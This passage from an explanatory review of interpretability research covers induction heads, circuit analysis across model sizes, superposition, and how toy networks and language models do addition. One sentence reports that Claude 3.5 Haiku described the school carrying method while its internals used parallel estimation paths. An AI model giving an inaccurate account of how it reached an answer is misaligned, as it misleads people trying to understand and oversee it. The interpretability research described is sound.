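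Patrick Butlin and three co-authors make this point about selection in their *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, written at Anthropic's invitation. They distinguish three claims: that the models have a set of representations they can report and reason with, that they have a unified stream of such representations, and that they have a workspace with all the features the theory describes. They think the study strongly supports the first claim and gives suggestive but inconclusive evidence for the second. To support the third, it would also have to show separate specialised modules that all receive the same information, which Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found. They also note that information in the J-space spreads through successive layers, whereas in the brain it is thought to circulate through recurrent loops.

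Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory of the brain, are more enthusiastic. They suggest that a workspace may be a universal solution to flexible processing, on which brains and machines converge. Two cases are weak support for a universal claim, and these two are not independent. Claude learned from text written by people, who presumably have such a workspace, so it may have picked up part of the organisation from them. The physical arrangement also seems to differ, since Dehaene and Naccache expect the brain to use specialised neurons with long fibres, while the J-space is spread over the same units as everything else in the model.

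The theory was most productive when they used it to propose further experiments. People seem to need awareness to link two stimuli separated by a gap in time, but not to link two that overlap. At their suggestion, the Anthropic team devised a version for the model in which the first word of a sequence determines the last. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space made the model worse at this task when other words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent.

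## Carrying a result from small to large language models

Researchers know the most about the internal mechanisms of language models far smaller than the ones people use. They have checked several findings from small models in larger ones. What a component does has usually carried over better than how much the model depends on it.

### Induction heads and learning from the prompt

Suppose a text mentions the Dursleys, the family in *Harry Potter*, and the model splits their name into the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys". When the name comes up again and the model has just read "urs", an induction head can supply the rest:

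1. At the first mention, a previous-token head adds a signal to the stream of "leys" that the token before it was "urs".
2. At the second "urs", the induction head looks for a token with that signal, so it attends to "leys".
3. The head copies "leys" forward, which raises its logit.

The rule works for any tokens, including random ones. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, therefore defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random sequences. More than one mechanism can fit this definition. In GPT-2 they saw evidence of a different mechanism, in which an earlier head finds the previous "urs" and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the next position.

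The rule also predicts mistakes the models make. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice and then by "Potter". As induction heads formed during training, the models became worse at predicting that "Potter".

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its predictions. They studied 34 models, the largest with about 13 billion parameters. To measure in-context learning, they subtracted the loss at the 500th token of a text from the loss at the 50th, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the right token. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and induction heads formed in the same window. A difference of 0.4 means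 that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times (e^0.4) as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th.

To find out whether the heads caused the improvement, they changed the design of some models. A one-layer model normally can't form an induction head, because the previous-token head has to act first. In attention, each token has a *key*, a list of numbers that heads use to decide whether to attend to it. The new design let each head mix a token's key with the key of the token before it:

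new key_j = s × key_j + (1 − s) × key_(j−1)

Training chose the value of s, between 0 and 1, for each head. One-layer models then showed the jump in in-context learning, and larger ones showed it earlier than before. The researchers also removed induction heads from small models made only of attention heads, and almost all of the in-context learning disappeared. They had no such ablations for their full-scale models, and rated their own evidence accordingly:

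| Claim about induction heads | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" bases its case for large models partly on an explicit analogy with small ones. The measurements looked alike at every size, so the simplest explanation was that the mechanism was the same. But the paper also notes that larger models have room for other combinations of attention heads, which might matter more above some size.

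Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found something close to this. They studied few-shot learning, in which the prompt gives some examples of a task and the model has to continue. After "hot: cold, big: small, tall:", for instance, it should answer "short". A head that looks for an earlier "tall" won't find one. Function-vector heads could help here, because their activity encodes the task itself, such as giving the opposite. To find them, the researchers shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer taught the task, and replaced one head's output with its average over correct prompts:

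score = p(right answer, with the head replaced) − p(right answer, without the replacement)

Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of induction heads with the top 2% of function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven models, no head was in both groups, and in the other five the groups overlapped by 5% to 15%. But function-vector heads tended to score higher on induction than about 90% of all heads, so an experiment that removes "induction heads" can remove some function-vector heads too. They therefore removed each kind while keeping the top heads of the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy only about as much as removing random heads did, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it substantially. In the smallest model, removing either kind had about the same effect.

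This doesn't refute the 2022 result on its own measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with at least 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected that difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap between the two effects shrank as models grew. Both teams called what they measured in-context learning, but which heads matter more depends on the measure used.

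Induction heads also remain important for some tasks in larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the output of all induction heads to zero while models learned artificial token sequences from the prompt. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then performed no better than chance. A 3-billion-parameter model became much worse but stayed above chance, so it probably had another way to do part of the task.

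The two kinds of head may be related. In Pythia models, induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Some function-vector heads began as induction heads, but no head changed the other way. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simpler induction mechanism helps the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism, and they suggest testing this by removing induction heads during training. If they are right, a small or briefly trained model may contain an early version of the mechanism a larger one eventually uses.

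### The same procedure with different heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on the name task in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They looked for circuits for this and three other simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points in training. They first traced the name circuit in Pythia 160M and found the same steps as in GPT-2 small, except that copy-suppression heads, the negative heads that work against the right name in GPT-2 small, help in Pythia by lowering the score of the wrong name.

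They then measured how much of each step depends on the heads they had identified:

share = (effect of ablating these heads) / (effect of ablating everything that could affect this step)

In models with 160 million parameters or more, the shares were generally above 50%, and the name movers and copy-suppression heads together scored above 70%. Once the circuit had formed, the shares stayed fairly stable for the rest of training.

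The individual heads were less stable. In Pythia 160M, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion training tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, though the model could still do the task. The larger models had heads that specialise in detecting duplicate tokens, which were absent from the 160M circuit. Circuits also tended to have more components in larger models. The correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task, but each figure was based on at most six models.

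This is good evidence that the name procedure recurs across a nearly twentyfold range of sizes. But all the models belong to one family and were trained on the same data. Tigges and colleagues also chose tasks that small models can do, and think that harder tasks, which allow more algorithms, may show less agreement. Their result can be reconciled with Xu's finding that Pythia 1B did no worse without the heads that look like name movers if that model relies mainly on copy suppression, which Tigges and colleagues scored together with name moving. Someone looking for the procedure in a larger model should therefore measure copy suppression and name moving separately.

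### A task that only the large model could do

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, answered multiple-choice exam questions. The 7-billion-parameter version got 26% right when it had to give the letter, barely above chance, and 32% when the researchers scored the text of the answers. The large version got 68% and 65%. The smaller one apparently had some of the knowledge but couldn't match an answer to its letter. The researchers therefore had no small-model circuit to look for in the large model, and they tested whether the methods of circuit analysis would work on a model that size.

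The methods worked well for finding the parts of the model involved in answering multiple-choice questions. Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads, but 32 heads and 13 MLP layers made 80% of the direct contribution to the right letter. When the researchers replaced the activity of all 45 with their activity on another question, the model mostly gave that question's letter. Some earlier heads gather information from the text of the right answer. "Correct letter" heads then attend to that answer's letter and copy it.

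Chinchilla's late heads attended to the answer letters rather than the answer texts. This ruled out an idea suggested by analogy with induction heads in small models, that Chinchilla moves each letter's identity to the text of its answer and then reads it from there.

It was harder to say what the correct-letter heads look for. The researchers guessed that it was something like "the third item in a list". They compressed the information that these heads use to tell the letters apart into three dimensions, with no loss of performance on the original questions. Then they changed the questions:

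| Change | Result with the compressed version |
|---|---|
| Different separators, or no introductory sentence | About as good as before |
| Random capital letters instead of A to D | Recovered a third to a half of the loss |
| The numbers 1 to 4 instead of A to D | Little to test, because the model did badly and these heads seemed not to contribute |

The heads therefore seem to use both an item's place in the list and something specific to the letters A to D. The result with random letters is the most useful part of the study for extrapolation, because the description had seemed complete on ordinary exam questions.

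### Attention design as well as size

In standard attention, each head computes its own keys and its own *values*, the information it copies from the tokens it attends to. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared Pythia, which uses standard attention, with Qwen2.5, which uses grouped-query attention. He repeatedly ablated the most important remaining head and counted how many ablations it took to cause 80% of the possible damage.

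| Task | Pythia 160M, 1.4B, 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Continuing repeated random tokens | over 20, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Recalling facts that every model in the family knows | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

The two families differ greatly, but neither shows a steady increase with size. Venkatesh concludes that attention design matters more than the number of parameters, and that large models with grouped attention may be easier to study than people assume.

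The design may not explain the whole difference, because the two families also differ in their training data, tokenizers and training recipes, as he acknowledges, and they got different prompts for the factual questions. The counts may not be comparable either, because an ablation disables six or seven heads at once in the Qwen models if it removes a shared set of values.

The location of the damage is also suspicious. In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for both names and facts is in the first layer. Such a head might not carry a name or a fact, but instead supply something the whole network needs, like the neurons in Yavuz's capital-city experiment. Ablating it on an unrelated task would help test this.

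Some of Venkatesh's numbers also need checking. He found no working induction heads in Pythia 160M, but Yin and Steinhardt found similar induction scores across model sizes, including in a version of that model. For factual recall in the smallest Qwen model, Venkatesh reports eight ablations in the text but one in the table. His study is a good reason to include attention design in any comparison between models, but it is not yet good evidence of what attention design does.

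### Superposition from toy models to Claude

A toy model can also predict something about larger networks in general. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic asked how a network could represent more features than it has dimensions. Their toy model compresses a list of features x into fewer numbers and tries to recover it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Suppose a network must store two features, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, in a single number h. It can store h = x₁ − x₂, then read x₁ as ReLU(h) and x₂ as ReLU(−h). If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0, then h is 0.8 and both readings are right. If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0.5, then h is 0.3, and the readings of 0.3 and 0 are both wrong.

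If each feature is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the other, both are present and interfere in only 0.25% of inputs. Storing x₁ alone would lose x₂ in 5% of them. Sharing therefore works well when features are rare and badly when they usually occur together. Elhage and colleagues call this sharing *superposition*. With five features and two dimensions, their network stored only the two most important features if all five were always present. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

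If language models do the same, a layer could hold many more features than it has neurons, and a single neuron would often respond to unrelated things. To look for such features, researchers train a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. By mid-2024, researchers could do this for models with billions of parameters, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). That year, Anthropic researchers applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, with a dictionary of up to 34 million directions. One direction was active when the input mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, in any of several languages, or included a photograph of it. When the researchers amplified this direction, the model wrote that it was the bridge.

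This supports the idea that large models represent many rare features as directions, and that these directions can affect the output. It is weaker evidence that the models have more features than dimensions, because the researchers chose the size of the dictionary, and about 65% of the directions in the largest dictionary were never active. Readable directions are also not enough to show that a model learned the features. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and got directions that scored about as well on automated interpretability tests as those from trained transformers. Barez and colleagues list further problems, including duplicated features and features that change with the autoencoder's random seed.

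The toy model's geometry has much less support in large models. The keys for A, B, C and D in Chinchilla's correct-letter heads form a tetrahedron, one of the shapes the toy model produces, but this doesn't confirm that the geometry carries over. Four points never need more than three dimensions once their average is subtracted, and if they are all equally far apart they must form a tetrahedron, with or without superposition. The toy model's neatest shapes also come from features that are independent and equally important, whereas in real text "Golden Gate" and "San Francisco" often occur together.

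### Sudden generalisation

Small networks trained on artificial tasks sometimes show *grokking*, which means they fit their training examples long before they start getting new ones right. These networks usually go through the same small set of examples many times, whereas a language model sees most of its training text only once or a few times. Nobody sets aside examples of each of the language model's skills for testing, either.

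To look for something similar in language models, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on web text. They tested them on pairs such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches", where the model should find the correct sentence more probable. A pair counted as exposed if its key phrase, here "this sketch" or "this sketches", occurred word for word in the training text. They then calculated:

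lag = step at which unexposed pairs reach 80% accuracy − step at which exposed pairs do

For five of the six kinds of grammar that met the criteria, the exposed pairs usually reached that point 100 to 900 steps before the others. Random splits of the same pairs into groups of the same sizes rarely produced lags that long.

The delay is real but only loosely resembles grokking, because the models didn't master the exposed pairs and then stay near chance on the rest for a long time. Exposed phrases may also be easier because phrases that occur word for word on the web probably contain more common words, and random division doesn't control for that. The largest model had only 130 million parameters. Muckatira and colleagues mention a study of grokking in large models, but it tested them after further fine-tuning, so its results may not come from pretraining alone.

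The formation of induction heads is a better example of a sudden change that recurs in models of different sizes. Tigges and colleagues found that these heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens in most of their models. This is close to the window Olsson and colleagues reported and to the timing of Trott's previous-token heads.

### The objection from complex systems

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that this kind of analysis will work on large models at all. They see these models as complex systems, like the weather or the brain, whose behaviour comes from huge numbers of weak interactions. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following each molecule. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, but people want an explanation short enough to keep in mind. If a paragraph could explain the model, they argue, a much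 simpler model should have been able to do the same job. Any short explanation will also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

Hendrycks and Hiscott add that the field's record is poor. They cite Google DeepMind's decision to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority after these did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. They also cite the Chinchilla study, which they say took months and produced an explanation that held up less well when the task format changed slightly. They recommend starting from patterns of activity across many neurons, which researchers can identify and then strengthen or suppress to change a model's behaviour.

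Their account of Chinchilla is too harsh, since the explanation still held after changes to the separators and the introduction. But it held less well with random letters. Their strongest point is about unusual cases, because a safety researcher cares about exactly the inputs on which a description that fits exam questions may fail.

The argument about length is strongest against attempts to explain a whole model. The survey by Barez and colleagues calls this aim "ambitious" and distinguishes it from the "pragmatic" aim of helping with particular safety tasks. A researcher may only want to know how a model picks a name or a letter, and the explanation can be short even if the model is enormous.

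Much of what researchers have found also fits the weather analogy. Hodgkin and Huxley explained the nerve impulse without following molecules. In Pythia, the steps of the name procedure stayed the same while the heads that carried them out changed, so the steps are the higher-level pattern that Hendrycks and Hiscott tell researchers to look for. A reader who commented on their essay reported a related result from a language model with 3 billion parameters. In that model, 13 of 15 features had almost no effect when removed individually, but removing some groups of features that were active together had two to seven times the effect of removing the most influential single feature. This is one person's unreviewed result, but it suggests that the two approaches can meet at the level of feature groups.

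Results described at a higher level still need to be tested in the larger model. A pattern of activity that controls honesty in a small model may not control it in a large one, just as induction heads turned out to matter less for few-shot learning.

### Testing a small-model finding at scale

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a frontier model's few-shot learning depends on function-vector heads. Before looking at any larger model, she should write down her prediction, how she will measure it, and what result would count as failure. For instance, she could predict that removing the top 2% of these heads, while leaving induction heads in place, will lower few-shot accuracy by at least 20 percentage points more than removing random heads. If she doesn't fix the measure in advance, she could switch to the loss difference afterwards and reach the opposite conclusion.

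The researcher should then test the prediction at four or more sizes, with several random seeds at each. A difference between two sizes means little if two seeds of the same size differ just as much. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) compared five training runs of GPT-2 small and found that, late in training, only about 6% of the neurons in one run had a close counterpart in another, by the paper's main criterion. Removing these shared neurons changed the output much more than removing the other 94% or so, which is surprising and needs to be replicated. But the results suggest that a component found with one seed is a poor one to look for at other sizes until the researcher has checked for it with other seeds.

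She could vary the architecture by training pairs of small models with the same data, tokenizer and training recipe, and giving only one model in each pair grouped-query attention. Venkatesh says his comparison lacks this controlled experiment. If the prediction holds for only one design, she needs to know which design the frontier model uses before going further.

Finally, she should intervene in the frontier model itself. She can start with the heads that score highest on the function-vector test, but should also search for other components that affect the answer, because a larger model may have mechanisms that the small ones lack. Her prompts should include unusual ones, such as tasks with arbitrary labels, because the description of Chinchilla's heads began to fail on those. If the developer keeps the weights private, she can't do this, but she can still publish the trend across the smaller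 models as a forecast that someone with access could check.

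## A worked case: addition from toy networks to large language models

Addition is a good task for following one claim from toy networks into language models. The claim is that a network adds two numbers by turning them into angles. It comes from networks that do *modular addition*, adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p, the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 4 = 1.

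### The clock algorithm

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer does modular addition with p = 113. A transformer starts from an *embedding* of each token, the list of numbers with which the token enters the residual stream. In the trained network, the embeddings placed the numbers from 0 to 112 around several circles. On a circle with frequency k, each number is w = 360° × k / p further round than the one before, so the number a lies at angle wa. For each circle, Nanda and colleagues proposed these steps:

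1. Represent a as the point (cos wa, sin wa), and b as (cos wb, sin wb).
2. Multiply the coordinates to get the point for the sum:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb
3. Compare this point with the point for each possible answer c:
   logit(c) ∝ cos(w(a+b)) cos wc + sin(w(a+b)) sin wc = cos(w(a+b−c))

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero, so the right answer gets the highest logit. With modulus 12 and k = 1, each step is 30°. To add 9 and 3, the network adds 270° and 90° and gets 360°, which is the position of 0. The logit is 1 for the answer 0, about 0.87 for 1 and 11, and −1 for 6.

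With modulus 113, the wrong answers next to the right one would get 0.998 at the lowest frequency, almost the same as the right answer's 1. At frequency 40, the same neighbours are 127° away and get −0.61. Adding the logits from several circles therefore makes the right answer stand out.

### The pizza algorithm

The clock has to multiply coordinates of a by coordinates of b. Attention can do this, because it multiplies what it copies from a token by a weight that depends on the tokens. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, studied what a network learns when its attention is fixed, so that it can only add the two embeddings together. They used modulus 59. The average of the two points on a circle is:

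cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

This point lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre at half the angle of the sum. Every pair with the same remainder falls on the same line, because adding p to a + b turns the half-angle by a multiple of 180°. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza, and the network only has to identify the line closest to the point to find the answer.

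The network can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The difference |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, so it doubles the half-angle and recovers the angle of the sum. The result is:

logit(c) ≈ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

This is the clock's logit multiplied by an extra factor, which shrinks as a and b move apart on the circle. Four sums with the answer 0 modulo 12 show the effect at k = 1:

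| Sum | Clock's logit for 0 | Pizza's logit for 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 + 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 + 5 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 8 + 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 9 + 3 | 1 | 0 |

The pizza algorithm fails on 9 + 3 because the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, so their average is its centre. The numbers 8 and 2 also average to the centre, but their sum is 10, so the centre does not determine the sum. In both cases the extra factor is |cos 90°| = 0, which gives every possible answer a logit of zero.

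With modulus 12, adding pizzas at other frequencies doesn't solve this. At every odd frequency, 9 and 3 are still opposite. At even frequencies they coincide, so the factor is 1, but the correct answer, 0, also coincides with 6, so the two get the same logit. Zhong and colleagues found that their networks had also formed "accompanying" pizzas, which place a and b at double the frequency but score the answers at the original one. The extra factor is then −cos(w(a−b)). For 9 and 3 this is −cos 180° = 1, and 0 gets the highest logit. An accompanying pizza alone would get 3 + 3 wrong, but the main pizza is strongest there and can outweigh it.

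An odd modulus such as 59 avoids the problem more easily because no two numbers are exactly opposite. Numbers 29 apart are nearly opposite at frequency 1, where the factor is 0.03, but at frequency 2 the factor is almost 1, and each answer still has its own place on the circle. The network with fixed attention got 33% of sums right using one circle, 91% using three, and 100% using all six, three of which were accompanying pizzas.

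### Telling the two apart

A second network, with ordinary attention, also got every sum right, so Zhong and colleagues could not distinguish the two networks by their answers. A pizza network uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so a small change to the embedding of a should have the same effect on a logit as the same change to the embedding of b. In a clock network, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the value of the other. The researchers compared the two effects for many sums and found an average similarity of 0.99 in the network with fixed attention and 0.33 in the network with ordinary attention.

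They also tested for the extra factor. If a network uses the pizza algorithm, the logit of the right answer should depend on the difference between a and b. For each network, they took the variation in this logit among sums with the same difference and divided it by the variation among all sums. The ratio was 0.85 with ordinary attention and 0.17 with fixed attention, so the difference largely determined the logit in the fixed-attention networks.

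With only one circle kept, the fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b, as the pizza formula predicts. The pizza formula then explained over 99% of the variance in the network's logits, while the clock formula explained about 75%. The other network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. These tests are persuasive because they check predictions about where each algorithm should lose accuracy.

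Which algorithm a network learned depended on its design. Zhong and colleagues varied the mix of fixed and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention rose, networks tended to switch from the pizza algorithm to the clock, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch. Some networks seemed to use both algorithms, on different circles, but many used neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones, placed the numbers on nearly perfect circles. Others arranged them along lines or three-dimensional curves, which the researchers left for future study.

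### One algorithm or two

Two papers from 2025 argue that the differences between these networks are smaller than they seem. According to McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out one strategy, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. With this theorem, one can add 7 and 10 modulo 12 by working with smaller remainders. The answer leaves remainder 2 after division by 3, so it must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. It leaves remainder 1 after division by 4, so it must be 1, 5 or 9. The answer is therefore 5, the only number on both lists.

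A prime modulus such as 59 has no such divisors, but a network can do something similar. At frequency 20, moving from 0 to 3 turns only about 6° around the circle. A neuron that responds to 0 at this frequency therefore also responds to 3, 6, 53 and 56, which is roughly the set of multiples of 3. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Neurons at other frequencies respond to other sets that contain the answer, and the network outputs the number that the sets have in common.

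A few frequencies are enough for this. McCracken and colleagues consider a network that adds up the clock's logits from m randomly chosen frequencies. With probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every other by more than δm if:

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For a probability of one half and a lead of 10% of the highest possible logit, modulus 59 requires 4 frequencies and modulus 5,900 requires only 8. In experiments, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, both in transformers with either kind of attention and in networks made only of MLP layers. This is good evidence for a shared strategy. But the strategy does not determine how a network combines a and b at each frequency, which is where the clock and the pizza differ.

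Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and argue that trained networks do not learn the clock at all. They studied what the first MLP neurons receive before applying their ReLUs. For each neuron, it is close to:

cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)

The angles φ₁ and φ₂ determine which numbers excite the neuron most. If they are equal in every neuron, the neurons depend only on the sum of the two embeddings, and the points for all pairs form a flat disc, as in the pizza. If they vary independently, the neurons keep the two positions separate. A pair of positions on two circles is a point on a *torus*, the surface of a ring doughnut. Each point has four coordinates, and adding them in pairs, as in (x₁ + x₃, x₂ + x₄), maps the torus onto the disc, so the disc is a linear projection of the torus, like a shadow.

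Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the disc in networks with either kind of attention. One was the network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the clock. In that network, two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variance among neurons with the same frequency. They found a torus in MLP networks that receive the two embeddings side by side instead of added together.

This is strong evidence against the clock as an account of that layer, because a clock would already have a circle for the sum there. It is weaker evidence that networks with different attention work the same way throughout. Their gradients and logits differed greatly in the 2023 tests, and a shared shape in one layer does not by itself explain why. Grouping the disc and the torus in one family also overlooks the information lost in the projection. For example, modulo 12, the sums 9 + 3 and 8 + 2 share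 a point on the disc at the lowest frequency but have separate points on the torus.

Whether the clock and the pizza are "the same mechanism" depends on the level of description:

| Level | Are they the same? |
|---|---|
| Answers | Yes, both give a + b modulo p |
| Strategy | Yes, both narrow down the answer at several frequencies |
| Combining a and b | No, the clock multiplies coordinates, while the pizza averages them and takes absolute values |
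| Logits at one frequency | No, only the pizza's logits shrink as a and b move apart |

### Fast and slow waves in language models

Ordinary addition has no modulus, but the last digit of a sum is its remainder after division by 10, so a language model could use circles to find that digit by modular addition. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, looked for signs of this in GPT-2 XL, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93" until it got 99.7% of new sums right.

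A Fourier transform breaks a pattern down into waves. In the model's logits, slow waves with long periods favoured all the numbers near 108, the correct answer. Fast waves, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, favoured numbers with the right remainders. The wave with period 2, for example, raised the scores of all even numbers. The five strongest waves together identified 108, though no single wave did.

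To test whether the model relies on these waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered them out of the outputs of its attention layers, its MLP layers or both, and measured its accuracy:

| Filtered layers | Without slow waves | Without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Without slow waves in the MLP layers, the model was often off by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without fast waves in the attention layers, its answers were off by less than 6. The MLP layers therefore mainly estimate the size of the sum, and the attention layers mainly supply the remainders.

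The fast waves came from pretraining. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL on the same sums from random weights, its accuracy reached only 94.4%, its errors were often off by one, and it showed no strong fast waves. GPT-2 small reached only 54% from random weights, but when they gave it fixed number embeddings from a pretrained model, it reached 100% with each of five seeds. This is good evidence that the embeddings contain something useful for addition, although the experiment transplanted whole embeddings, not just their periodic part.

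Zhou and colleagues also looked at the mistakes of models whose internals they couldn't examine. All the wrong answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 87% of those from PaLM 2, were off by a multiple of 10. They suggested that these models use fast waves too, but this is weak evidence, because a model that added digit by digit and failed to carry would also be off by a multiple of 10.

### Numbers on a helix

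Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, made a more specific claim, which is that language models use the clock. They studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. The researchers described the representation of a number a with nine quantities:

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

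With only one period, this would be a helix, on which numbers go round a circle while also rising in a straight line. To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model with the wrong first number, then patched in activity from a run with the right one. Patching in all of the activity raised the right answer's logit by 8.3. Patching in only the fitted helix raised it by 7.2, compared with 6.1 for the nine directions in which the activity varied most. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

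The helix did worse than those nine directions on some other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5 and whole-number division by 5, so the models may represent properties of numbers that addition doesn't require.

In GPT-J, the computation seems to run as follows:

1. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token.
2. MLP layers 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for a + b.
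3. MLP layers 19 to 27 convert this helix into logits.

The helix for a + b is well supported. At some layers, patching in its nine quantities restored the right answer better than patching in 27 ordinary directions. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the MLP layers create it from the helices for a and b. They suspect that the model uses trigonometric identities, as the clock does, and note that Nanda and colleagues could not isolate this step in the toy network either.

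This gap matters because the clock and the pizza differ in the combining step. Both produce a representation of a + b, so finding one does not show that a model uses the clock. In GPT-J the MLP layers do most of the combining, which is some reason to suspect the pizza, because in the toy networks the pizza was associated with strong MLP layers and the clock with strong attention. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the clock may be only one of several methods a model uses at once. The helix for a + b also had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

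### Many small rules and parallel paths

Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. Under this account, individual neurons follow simple rules. One neuron might respond when the answer lies in a certain range, another when it has a certain remainder when divided by some number, and each slightly raises the logits of the numbers that fit. The right answer gets the highest logit because it satisfies more of the rules than any other number.

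This account partly overlaps with the helix account. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the important neurons in GPT-J respond periodically to a, b and a + b, mostly with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 follows a remainder rule and also responds to one position on the circle with period 10. The accounts differ on whether these neurons work as parts of one procedure. Replacing the inputs of the top 1% of neurons with periodic formulas kept about 75% of the performance those neurons give with their real inputs. This supports the idea that the neurons share a periodic form, but the missing quarter could come from rules that don't fit it.

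In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported a similar mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used attribution graphs, which trace a computation through a simplified copy of the model. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the size of the sum and another determined its last digit from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the 1.

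The two paths closely match Zhou and colleagues' slow and fast waves, even though they come from a different model and a different method. But the digit path looked more like a memorised table, with features for pairs such as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". A model with such a table wouldn't need to add angles. There are only 100 pairs of last digits, so memorising them is a realistic alternative to the clock and the pizza.

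### Why a Fourier spike is not enough

Much of the case for circles in language models began with Fourier spikes, which are periods at which a pattern is much stronger than at neighbouring periods. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a spike shows that a model represents remainders in a usable form. It found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every pretrained system it examined. The systems included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, newer recurrent models such as Mamba, and GloVe and FastText, two older methods that assign each word a fixed list of numbers.

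The same spikes appeared in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, with no model involved. People presumably write round numbers such as 50 and 200 more often than their neighbours, which is enough to make the counts rise every ten numbers.

Fu and colleagues then trained probes to read a number's remainder from its embedding. They scored them with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

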